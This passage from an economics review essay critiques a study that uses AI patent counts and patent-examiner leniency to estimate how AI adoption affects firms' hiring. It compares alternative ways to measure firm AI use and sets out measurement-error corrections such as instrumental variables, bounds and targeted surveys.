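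The error from bought software lowers the estimate, while the errors from changing jobs and better-funded firms probably raise it. Chen and colleagues provide no evidence on whether the errors raise or lower the estimate overall, so 3 percent cannot be treated as a lower limit on the effect of using AI in hiring.

### Lenient examiners as an instrumental variable

Chen and colleagues use an instrumental variable based on differences between patent examiners to rule out the influence of good management. Some examiners approve many more applications than others, so whether a firm gets a patent depends partly on which examiner reads its application.

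The method comes from Sampat and Williams (2019). *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation* studied American patents on human genes. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams used differences in leniency between patent examiners, and found that gene patents had on average no important effect on later research and investment.

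Chen and colleagues calculate the share of non-AI patent applications that each examiner in China approved from 2010 to 2017. They average this share over the examiners who received a firm's AI applications in a given year. In the first stage, they test whether this average, their instrument, predicts the firm's AI patent stock. With controls, an average 10 percentage points higher goes with 4.2 more patents. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts the stock, is 14.98, and researchers often treat anything above 10 as adequate.

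In the second stage, Chen and colleagues estimate how skills change with the part of the stock that leniency predicts. The coefficients are 0.0003 for aligned skills and 0.0004 for non-aligned skills, or about 4.5 and 6 percent per standard deviation. They consider these close enough to the original estimates to support a causal interpretation.

### Approval does not change how a firm hires

The stock counts applications whether or not an examiner approves them. The decision also comes well after filing. According to gov.cn's *专利和商标审查“十四五”规划* (2022), China's plan for patent and trademark examination, the office had reduced the average examination time for invention patents to 20 months by 2020. A lenient examiner who receives an application filed in 2019 will usually approve it in 2020 or 2021, and that approval can't affect how many applications the firm had filed by the end of 2019.

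Yet leniency predicts the stock in the same year. Perhaps Chen and colleagues counted only approved patents in this part of the analysis, since they describe the instrument as changing how many patents a firm receives. Or perhaps lenient examiners in earlier years encouraged firms to file more. Leniency may also be related to the firm's field, and firms in some fields may file more AI applications.

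Even if the stock counted only approved patents, the instrument would not solve the mismatch between holding patents and using AI. Two firms with the same engineers, software and recruiters might each file 40 AI applications. If one has more lenient examiners, it might receive 30 patents while the other receives 20. The first firm would have more legal rights, but neither would have changed how it uses AI in hiring.

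The same point follows from the algebra. Let z be examiner leniency, x the patent stock, x* the firm's use of AI in hiring, and y the skills it lists. If

y = a + b x* + e

where b is the effect of AI use and e is everything else, the instrumental-variable estimate approaches

[b Cov(z, x*) + Cov(z, e)] / Cov(z, x)

If leniency doesn't change the use of AI in hiring, Cov(z, x*) is zero and b disappears from the estimate. The estimate should then be zero unless leniency is related to job advertisements in some other way, so a positive estimate would be a warning sign.

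Sampat and Williams did not face this problem, because they studied the effect of patenting a gene, and an examiner decides whether the patent is granted. Chen and colleagues use the same instrument to study a firm's ability to work with AI, which the firm already has before an examiner reviews its patent application.

### How a patent can affect hiring without AI

A patent can change a firm in several ways unrelated to AI in the personnel department. In *What Is a Patent Worth*, Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist (2020) compared American startups whose first applications went to lenient or strict examiners. Those that received a patent had on average 55 percent higher employment growth, measured over five years according to the patent blog Written Description (2017). More employees usually means more vacancies, which would raise any count of skills that adds up all of a firm's advertisements.

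Patents may also affect which jobs a firm needs to fill. Written Description summarizes a study by Melero, Palomeras and Wehrheim in which one additional patent reduced inventors' moves to other employers by about 25 percent. A firm that keeps its inventors has fewer to replace, so its mix of vacancies changes.

Effects on growth vary from place to place. *Patents, Firm Rents, and Worker Compensation* (Alam and Diegmann, 2026) used examiners at the European Patent Office to study German firms applying for their first patent. A successful application raised productivity and wages and made firms less likely to close, but surviving firms did not employ more people. *Tickets to the Global Market* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a first American patent led to higher export growth for Chinese firms.

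These studies mostly concern first patents, which probably matter more to a small firm than another patent does to a listed company with hundreds. Chen and colleagues also say that leniency did not predict firm size or the number of non-AI patents, which would be evidence against an effect through growth. But they offer the figures only on request.

Examiner leniency affects the value of patents as well as their number. Schuster (2023), in *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, found that American examiners who rarely reject applications also tend to issue broader and more valuable patents. Two firms with the same number of patents could therefore hold rights of different value. An analysis that attributes the whole effect of leniency to the number of patents will overstate the effect of each additional patent.

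### Two sample sizes and a narrow margin of error

Both stages of an instrumental-variable analysis should use the same observations, but here the first stage has 28,428 and the second has 450,538. The first stage may have one observation per firm per year, and the second may have one for each occupation within each firm and year. Even so, 28,428 observations over five years would mean almost 5,700 firms a year, which is strange because mainland China's stock exchanges had only about 5,000 listed companies at the end of 2022.

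The instrument also has no value for a firm that filed no AI applications in a given year, because there are no examiners to average. Yet the second stage has as many cells as the main analysis, which includes such firms. If Chen and colleagues set leniency to zero for these firms, the instrument would mainly distinguish firms that filed AI applications from firms that did not. For example, if a firm filed its first application and was assigned an examiner with a 50 percent approval rate, its leniency value would rise from 0 to 0.5. That change would reflect the firm's decision to file, which is not random.

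The standard errors are surprising too. Estimates that use an instrument are normally much less precise, because they rely only on the part of the stock that the instrument predicts. If the 28,428 observations were independent, an F-statistic of 15 would mean that leniency explained about 0.05 percent of the remaining variation in the stock. The standard error should then be more than 40 times as large as without the instrument. Observations from the same firm are not independent, but even with the equivalent of 1,000 independent observations, it should be about eight times as large. In the paper, it stays at 0.0001 for aligned skills and rises only to 0.0002 for the others. Extreme differences between firms could account for part of this gap, but given the two sample sizes, an error in the calculation is a real possibility.

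### Do patent offices assign examiners at random?

The instrument works only if lenient examiners don't systematically receive applications from firms that would have written different job advertisements anyway. Randomly assigning applications to examiners would guarantee this. Righi and Simcoe (2018) tested for random assignment in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, using 2.7 million American applications.

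The US patent office sends each application to a group of examiners who cover one area of technology, and a supervisor then chooses an examiner from the group. Righi and Simcoe tested whether examiners within a group received a random mix of inventions. In about 25 percent of their tests, the mix was so uneven that random assignment would produce it less than 1 percent of the time. Examiner specialization was still present in computing but weaker, which is somewhat encouraging for studies of AI.

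Two applications in the same narrow field and year were also 5.3 percentage points more likely to have the same examiner if they belonged to the same organization. The average chance was about 11 percent. The average leniency of a firm's examiners may therefore depend on a few people who review its applications repeatedly. Righi and Simcoe also found that more specialized examiners approved fewer applications, so a firm could get stricter examiners just by moving into a different technology.

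Responding to these findings in comments to Written Description, Sampat and Williams agreed that formal tests usually reject random assignment, but argued that the method can still work if assignment is unrelated to the outcomes under study. Researchers have to test this in each new sample. According to a 2022 update to the same post, the assumption is unlikely to hold for American applications after October 1, 2020, when the office introduced automated routing.

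Alam and Diegmann did carry out such tests for Europe. They argue that the assignment of examiners is close to random within a technology class, and found that lenient and strict examiners did not differ in experience, workload or the time they took. Chen and colleagues likewise say that assignment in China is close to random among applications in the same field at the same time. But their published first stage includes fixed effects only for firm and year, not technology field. If a firm moves from speech recognition to computer vision, and examiners in computer vision approve more applications, the measured leniency of the firm's examiners rises because the firm changed fields.

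Less is known about how the Chinese office assigns applications to examiners. China Daily's *Who decides if patents are granted or not* (2018), an official explanation for applicants, describes how the office sends applications to centers specializing in different technologies. Examiners then take them up in order of filing or under procedures set by the director. This partly fits Chen and colleagues' account, but it covers the order in which examiners handle applications, not how each application reaches a particular examiner. Nobody appears to have published a test like Righi and Simcoe's for China.

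Some applications also receive priority examination. WIPO's *Expedited Examination Programs of IP Offices* describes rules from August 2017 that gave priority to fields including new information technology, big data and cloud computing, and to industries that local governments wanted to encourage. Most applicants needed a recommendation from a provincial patent office or a national government department. These rules applied throughout the study and, as National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Revised Measures for Administration of Priority Examination of Patents* (2026) reports, remained in force until September 2026. Applications from AI firms with good government connections may therefore have been examined differently from those of other firms. Priority applications were not necessarily examined more leniently, but the rules make it less likely that all applications went through a single,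 neutral queue.

The plan on gov.cn lists further exceptions from before 2021, such as examining related applications together and checking some in advance at local centers. It reports that the number of patent examiners grew from 11,000 to 16,000 between 2015 and 2020. Examiners who joined after 2017 have no approval record from 2010 to 2017, the period Chen and colleagues use to measure leniency. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they treated applications that went to these examiners.

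### Invention, capability or use?

The study is most convincing as a description of firms that invent AI, which are the firms Chen and colleagues meant to capture. When a listed Chinese firm files more AI patent applications, its job advertisements seem to list slightly more skills, and this pattern holds under several definitions of those skills. A researcher studying how jobs change at AI developers could build on this result after checking that the number of advertisements does not explain it.

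A claim about capability goes further, because it is true only if what a firm's AI engineers know reaches the people who write its job advertisements. Chen and colleagues could look for signs of this in their own data. Patents on language processing should matter more than patents on computer vision, because writing a job description is a language task. Advertisements for accountants and sales staff, whose work has little to do with the inventions, should also improve. If only the advertisements for engineers changed, the reason would more likely be that the engineers' jobs had changed.

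The results show very little about AI use, although the abstract describes them as effects of "AI adoption". Chen and colleagues suggest that encouraging employers to adopt AI could help match workers with jobs, but most employers would adopt it by buying software, which the patent stock does not measure.

Chen and colleagues also contrast their findings with those of Wiles and Horton, who studied employers that received AI drafts of their job advertisements. Those employers posted more advertisements but did not make more hires. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing AI that only writes text from AI that helps a firm understand its own needs. The distinction may be useful, but they did not observe what any firm used AI for. Some firms may have used it to analyze their jobs, some to write advertisements, and some only in the products they sold.

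## Which other measures and corrections would narrow the gap?

Researchers who doubt that patents show which firms use AI can look at firms' staff, job advertisements, statements to investors, installed software, purchases and the patents they cite. Each source misses different firms and contains different errors.

| Source | What it observes | Firms it tends to miss | A typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
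| Résumés | People who develop AI | Buyers of finished tools | An employee who exaggerates |
| Job advertisements | Attempts to hire such people | Firms that aren't recruiting | A vacancy the firm never fills |
| Earnings calls | Managers' statements to investors | Private firms | A plan that comes to nothing |
| Installation records | The first known AI product at a firm | Firms whose AI comes inside other software | A trial at a single site |
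| Citations to AI patents | Inventions that build on AI | Firms without patents | A citation that a lawyer added |
| Spending and usage logs | Purchases, or activity on one vendor's system | Customers of other vendors | A subscription that nobody uses |

### AI staff and job advertisements

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured the share of each firm's American employees who work on AI, using 535 million résumés from around the world and 180 million American job advertisements.

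"Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation" uses job advertisements to identify AI skills. For each of about 15,000 skills, it calculates the share of advertisements requiring that skill that also mention AI or one of its main branches. This share was 90 percent for TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, and 0.3 percent for Microsoft Office. The paper then searches résumés for the 67 terms most closely tied to AI. By this measure, AI workers rose from 0.04 percent of listed firms' employees in 2007 to 0.29 percent in 2018.

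The main analysis covers about 2,000 listed firms outside the technology sector and compares changes from 2010 to 2018. Firms whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more had 19.5 percent more growth in sales, 18.1 percent more in employment and 22.3 percent more in market value. The growth began two to three years after they invested in AI. These firms also registered more trademarks and product patents, but neither their sales per worker nor their total factor productivity rose. Alderucci and colleagues, who used AI patents, found higher productivity among manufacturers, so the choice of measure may affect whether a study finds a productivity gain.

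Staff data can reveal AI work that a firm keeps secret instead of patenting, but like patents, they miss AI that a firm buys. A supermarket chain that pays for screening software needs no machine learning engineers, so its share of AI workers stays at zero. Babina and colleagues added outside AI software to the measure and got very similar results, but they detected that software through the same data on workers and jobs.

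Job advertisements are easier to obtain than résumés, but they show the workers a firm wants to hire rather than those it employs. They overstate a firm's AI workforce when it can't fill its vacancies, and they miss engineers who arrive through an acquisition. The correlation between firms' AI shares in job advertisements and in résumés was 0.27 in 2010 and rose to 0.48 by 2018.

Job advertisements also miss most firms that use AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 5.7 percent of American firms had at least one advertisement mentioning AI in November 2025, about a third of the share that reported using AI to the Census Bureau. Almost 90 percent of these advertisements came from 1 percent of firms. Counting every firm with at least one such advertisement as an adopter also favors large employers. If one advertisement in 100 mentioned AI regardless of who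 posted it, a firm with five advertisements would have a 5 percent chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with 500 a 99 percent chance.

Job advertisements would be a particularly bad source for a study like Chen and colleagues'. A firm that started asking for machine learning skills when hiring programmers would raise both its measured AI and its number of listed skills, even if nothing else had changed.

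Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, use résumés to find out what firms do with AI as well as how much of it they have. The February 2025 version describes how they used a language model to read the job descriptions of people who worked with AI and extract over a million uses from about 500,000 positions. One JP Morgan employee, for example, had worked on forecasting risk and fraud in lending. They then compared each use with about 20,000 tasks in the O*NET database.

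When a firm's AI became one standard deviation more relevant to a task, the firm's demand for skills related to that task fell by 2 percent relative to other skills. Chen and colleagues found that firms with more AI patents list more skills overall. Both results could be right, since a firm can drop the skills that AI replaces and add a larger number of new ones.

Hampole and colleagues acknowledge that résumés miss firms that outsource AI development. They cite a finding that only 49 percent of intensive AI users do AI research in-house, or 77 percent when larger employers count for more. They also report that their measure closely tracks the Census Bureau's survey. If that comparison uses the published survey results, which cover groups of firms, it can't show whether the measure is accurate for individual firms.

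### Earnings calls and installation records

Managers of listed companies hold quarterly calls with investors to present results and answer questions. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, searched 340,361 of these calls for AI terms and used a language model to classify whether each passage showed the company itself deploying or investing in AI. The model had to exclude general remarks about AI's promise and a greeting that mentioned AI only in the company's name, "SES AI". Its labels matched human labels on 87.2 percent of 500 test sentences.

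To filter out passing mentions, Rice and Guerrini count a firm as an adopter only after two consecutive quarters with evidence of AI. Of 13,331 listed firms, 2,756 met this standard by the end of 2025. The method can detect both bought AI and AI built in-house. But it depends on what managers choose to discuss, and few investors are likely to ask about uses such as screening job applicants.

Employment growth at firms that adopted AI slowed by about 1 percentage point a year compared with similar firms that had not. Babina and colleagues found faster employment growth at firms that hired AI workers. The two studies cover different years and countries, and one measures AI adoption while the other measures the hiring of AI workers. A firm that builds AI into its products may need more staff to make and sell them, while a firm that installs AI in its back office may need fewer.

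Rice and Guerrini also tried requiring the language model to be more confident in its classifications. In the simpler version of their analysis, the slowdown in employment growth rose from 1.4 percentage points to 1.5 at a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and to 2.7 at 90 or more. They think this is because classification errors had shrunk the original estimate. That may be right, but the stricter rule also cut the number of matched pairs from 1,296 to 633. The estimate could also have grown because firms that describe their AI more clearly use more of it.

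In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu date adoption using a commercial database of the software and hardware at firms' sites. They count a firm as an adopter from the year its first AI product, such as TensorFlow or Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, appears in the database. Of 2,600 listed American firms, 518 had adopted AI by 2021, the earliest in 2016.

Three years after adopting AI, these firms were filing 19.1 percent more patents than non-adopters, and the increase extended beyond AI patents. If adoption caused the increase, patents are partly a result of using AI. A researcher who used the patent stock to date adoption would then date it too late, and could mistake early benefits of AI for growth that came before adoption.

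Installation dates suit studies of what happens before and after a firm adopts AI. But the measure treats a firm with one AI product at one site the same as a firm that uses AI everywhere. Acharya and colleagues also included only firms with at least one patent during the period, so their results don't cover, for example, a supermarket chain without patents. The database draws partly on job advertisements, so it may share some of their errors.

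### Citations and combined measures

Some firms use AI in inventions that patent offices classify under other fields. *AI-Absorbing Innovation* (Morse and Nain, 2026) describes a microsurgery device that processes images with AI and cites earlier patents on face recognition. Morse and Nain count about 300,000 patents from 1979 to 2024 that are outside information technology but cite an AI patent.

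A firm whose share of such patents was one standard deviation higher had about 0.23 percent more employment growth a year over the next five years. The result barely changed after Morse and Nain controlled for the firm's number of AI employees. Citations can therefore supplement a count of AI patents in studies of invention, but they can't help with firms that have no patents.

Other researchers combine several sources. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (Wang and Wu, 2025) merged AI job advertisements, social media posts and news reports into one index for about 1,800 Chinese startups. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* added together measures of annual report wording, the value of AI assets and the share of AI job advertisements. Combining sources helps when their errors are separate, because an overstatement in one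 can offset an understatement in another, but it doesn't help with errors they share. For example, an index built from data on engineers, press coverage and job advertisements will miss the hiring software a firm buys if all three sources miss it.

When Wang and Wu tested their sources against AI patents, social media posts explained 0.6 percent of the variation in patents, news reports 2.5 percent and job advertisements 6.2 percent. They describe the correlation as strong because each relationship was statistically significant, but with 4,413 observations, even a weak relationship can be significant. The table converts the percentages into correlations and adds the other published comparisons.

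| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AI patents and AI staff or job advertisements, American listed firms | About 0.3 |
| AI patents and AI job advertisements, Chinese startups | 0.25 |
| AI patents and AI news reports, Chinese startups | 0.16 |
| AI patents and AI social media posts, Chinese startups | 0.08 |
| Patents that cite AI and AI staff, American listed firms | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| AI staff and AI job advertisements, American listed firms | 0.27 to 0.48 |

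Low correlations don't show which measure is wrong. Two accurate measures of different things, such as invention and use, could also have a correlation of 0.1.

Wang and Wu tested their index only on startups with at least one patent, which left out more than half of their data, so the test can't show whether the index is accurate for firms without patents. Yet the main reason to want another measure is to capture firms that use AI without patenting. A better test would compare the index with surveys or software contracts at firms without patents.

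### Spending, usage logs and a measure for hiring

Spending records can capture AI that a firm buys. The Chinese index takes its data on AI assets from the notes to companies' accounts, which list some software as well as equipment. But firms usually record a yearly software subscription as an expense, not an asset, so this source would miss a typical hiring tool. Card payments and invoices would include the subscription, although a bill from a large software company may not show whether the package includes AI.

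Usage logs come closer to measuring AI use than any other measure because they can show how often people use a tool. But each vendor's logs cover only its own customers. A firm that switched from OpenAI to Anthropic would appear in OpenAI's logs to have given up AI. Employees who use private accounts are also hard to match to an employer. Using a different set of logs can even reverse a result, as Yin and Ogut found for occupations.

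None of these measures isolates AI in hiring. Wang and Wu mention AI recruiting as a possible source of error in their own index, but consider it minor because over 95 percent of the AI job advertisements in their sample refer to product development or research. This supports using the index to study new products, but in a study of hiring it would mostly measure AI used for other purposes.

A good measure for hiring would record which tool an employer uses, at which stage, for which jobs and from what date. Vendors' contracts contain some of this, and a vendor may share its records, as pymetrics did with Bommasani and colleagues. But one vendor's records don't show which employers use a competitor. Researchers could also check which company hosts each employer's online application form. This would identify the system, but it wouldn't show whether the employer had switched on its AI features.

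Surveys can cover all vendors at once. The Census Bureau already asks whether firms use AI in human resources, but that category includes payroll and training. Separate questions about writing advertisements, searching for candidates, screening applications and scoring interviews would be more useful, and someone in recruitment should answer them. The questions should also describe the tools, since a manager may not think of a ranking feature as AI.

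Laws that require employers to disclose their tools could provide public data. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring. Employers that use one must have it audited for bias every year and publish a summary, but they decide whether their tool falls under the law. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). A published audit is good evidence that an employer uses such a tool, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

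### Using one measure to correct another

A researcher with two imperfect measures of AI can use one as an instrumental variable for the other. The table shows the four firms from the earlier attenuation example, with an added measure of AI staff on the same scale. In both measures, every firm's value is 5 too high or 5 too low.

| Firm | True capability | Patent stock | AI staff measure | Hires per recruiter |
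|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 25 | 15 | 20 |

A regression on patents alone gives 0.5 hires per patent, half the true effect. The instrumental-variable method compares firms that differ in AI staff. Firms B and D have the same staff measure, so only A and C affect the estimate. Firm C has 10 more patents than A and makes 10 more hires per recruiter, so the method gives the correct estimate of 1 hire per patent.

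This works because the errors in the two measures are unrelated. They point the same way at firms A and B and in opposite directions at C and D. In general, if b is the true effect, x* is true AI, and u and w are the errors in the two measures, the estimate approaches

b × Var(x*) / (Var(x*) + Cov(u, w))

when the errors are unrelated to true AI and to everything else that affects the outcome. If u and w are also unrelated to each other, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right. If the two measures tend to be wrong at the same firms in the same direction, the covariance is positive and the estimate is still too small. If a measure of building AI is too low exactly where a measure of buying it is too high, the covariance may be negative and the estimate too large.

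Measures based on patents and AI staff probably share errors. Both are too low at firms that buy their AI. Babina and colleagues also count an employee as an AI worker if the person obtained an AI patent that year or in the two years after, so a patent that mentions AI only in passing can raise both measures. Vendor records would be better to combine with patents in this respect, because the way a lawyer words a patent doesn't affect them.

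A single firm may have only a few recorded uses of AI, so the measured effect on each occupation is noisy. Hampole and colleagues therefore build an instrument from the average effect for the same occupation across many firms, which cancels out much of the noise.

Instruments that don't come from a second measure can also correct for random error. Researchers often get larger estimates with one, and may conclude that random error had made their original estimates too small. The last column below shows how reliable the original measure would have been if random error were the only reason for the increase.

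| Study and instrument | Increase in the estimate | Implied reliability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hampole and colleagues: ties to universities with growing numbers of AI graduates | 1.3 times | 0.77 |
| Wang and Wu, software startups: local AI policies and AI news in the industry | 2 times | 0.51 |
| Wang and Wu, makers of physical products: the same | 4.7 times | 0.21 |
| Morse and Nain: nearby AI patents from universities and federal laboratories | About 10 times | 0.10 |
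| *Domain AI Readiness*: regional AI policies | 10 to 20 times | 0.05 to 0.10 |

Measurement error could easily explain an increase of 30 percent, although Hampole and colleagues offer another explanation, that large and profitable firms adopt more AI but grow more slowly. For measurement error to explain an increase of ten times or more, at least 90 percent of the variation in the original measure would have to be error. It seems more likely that the instrument also affects firms in other ways, or that the firms it influences benefit unusually strongly. For example, a region that promotes AI may also offer companies cheap loans.

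### Upper and lower limits for yes-or-no measures

Instruments don't fully correct a yes-or-no measure, even when the errors have nothing to do with the instrument or the outcome. The false-positive rate is the share of non-users that a measure counts as users, and the false-negative rate is the share of users that it counts as non-users. The instrumental-variable estimate then approaches

true effect / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

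In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, 30 of the 315 that use AI in hiring hold AI patents, so the false-negative rate is 90.5 percent. Of the 685 non-users, 20 hold AI patents, so the false-positive rate is 2.9 percent. The denominator, which is one minus the two rates, is only 0.066, so the estimate is about 15 times the true effect.

The method divides the whole improvement by a much smaller change in patent holding, as with the earlier subsidy that led 100 firms to use AI in hiring but only ten of them to obtain patents. Here it would turn a true effect of 10 points into an estimate of about 151 points, which is impossible because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

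The plain comparison of firms with and without patents gives 3 points, 0.3 times the true effect. *Bounding Parameter Estimates with Nonclassical Measurement Error* (Black, Berger and Scott, 2000) shows that the true effect lies between estimates like this one, which are too small, and instrumental-variable estimates, which are too large. Here the limits are 3 and 151 points, a range so wide that the researcher learns almost nothing from it.

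A better measure narrows the range. Suppose vendor records identify 189 of the 315 users (60 percent) and wrongly include 137 of the 685 non-users (20 percent), perhaps because those firms bought a tool but never used it. Comparing firms by these records gives a difference of 3.9 points. Using the records as the measure of AI and patents as the instrument gives an estimate of 10 / (1 − 0.2 − 0.4), or 25 points. The researcher should therefore use the more accurate measure as the main one and patents only as the instrument.

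Comparing only the firms on which both measures agree raises the lower limit further.

| Firms | Number | Use AI in hiring | Vacancies filled within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents and vendor records both indicate AI | 22 | 18 (82%) | 58.2% |
| Neither indicates AI | 646 | 114 (18%) | 51.8% |

The difference is 6.4 points, so the true effect lies between 6.4 and 25 points. The smaller group has only 22 firms, so a real study would need far more data to estimate the 6.4-point limit precisely.

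Two yes-or-no measures can be enough to calculate the effect itself. They divide firms into four groups, which gives the researcher seven numbers: three independent shares and four average outcomes. There are also seven unknowns: the share of firms that use AI, two error rates for each measure, and the average outcomes of users and non-users. The researcher can solve for all of them if the measures do better than chance and if, among firms with the same AI use, their errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome.

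That condition may well fail. Large employers may be more likely both to file patents and to appear in vendors' records, whether or not they use AI. They may also fill vacancies at a different rate from smaller ones. The true effect could then lie outside the calculated limits.

### Surveying some of the firms

A more direct solution is to ask a sample of the firms whether they use AI in hiring. In the same example, 60 percent of patent holders would report using it, compared with 30 percent of other firms, a difference of 30 percentage points. Dividing the 3-point gap in vacancies by 0.30 gives the true effect, 10 points.

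This correction assumes that the surveyed firms resemble the others in their group and answer accurately. If managers at one in five firms that use AI said their firm didn't, the surveyed rates would be 48 and 24 percent, and the corrected effect would be 12.5 points instead of 10.

The correction also assumes that firms with and without patents would fill vacancies equally fast if they used the same AI, and that AI helps both groups equally. It multiplies every other difference between the groups along with the effect of AI. For example, if better management raised the rate at which patent holders fill vacancies by 1 point, the gap would be 4 points and the corrected effect 13.3 points.

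The survey should include extra patent holders. Suppose a study covers 10,000 firms, of which 5 percent hold AI patents, and has the budget for 400 interviews. A simple random sample would contain about 20 patent holders, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in AI use would run from about 8 to 52 percentage points. With 200 patent holders and 200 other firms, the interval would run from 21 to 39 points. Dividing the 3-point gap by 0.39 and 0.21 gives a range of about 8 to 14 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the gap itself.

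Even if the researcher knew the rates of AI use exactly, the corrected interval for 10,000 firms would be about 4 to 16 points. Comparing users and non-users directly among the 400 surveyed firms would give about 6 to 14, so a small sample with accurate records can be more informative than a much larger one that relies on patents. The direct comparison could still mislead, because firms that choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those that don't.

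The researcher also has to calculate the difference in AI use with the same controls as the effect. If the study controls for firm size, the researcher needs the difference among firms of similar size. Among the 100 large firms in the example, patent holders' rate of AI use is only 10 percentage points higher, and the estimated effect is 1 point, so dividing by 0.10 again gives 10 points. If the study uses firm fixed effects, the survey has to ask when each firm started using AI. If 12 percent of new patent holders and 10 percent of other firms start using AI during the study, the researcher has to divide by 0.02. A survey would need tens of thousands of firms to measure such a small difference well.

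### Choosing a measure for the question

| Research question | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|
| What happens to firms that invent AI? | AI patents, with AI staff to reveal unpatented work |
| Does building AI in-house help firms grow? | AI staff in résumés |
| What skills do AI developers look for? | AI job advertisements |
| How do investors respond to a firm's AI plans? | Earnings calls |
| What changes after a firm first installs AI? | Dated installation records |
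| How does AI spread into other kinds of invention? | Citations to AI patents |
| How much do employees use a particular tool? | That vendor's usage logs |
| How does AI change hiring? | Contracts for hiring tools, or a survey that names each stage |

A study of hiring can still use patents to control for invention. In the earlier example, where inventing AI raised employment and using AI tools lowered it, a regression with accurate measures of both patents and tool use would separate the two effects. If tool use is measured poorly, the coefficient on patents will still include part of its effect, so the researcher should put the most effort into measuring use.
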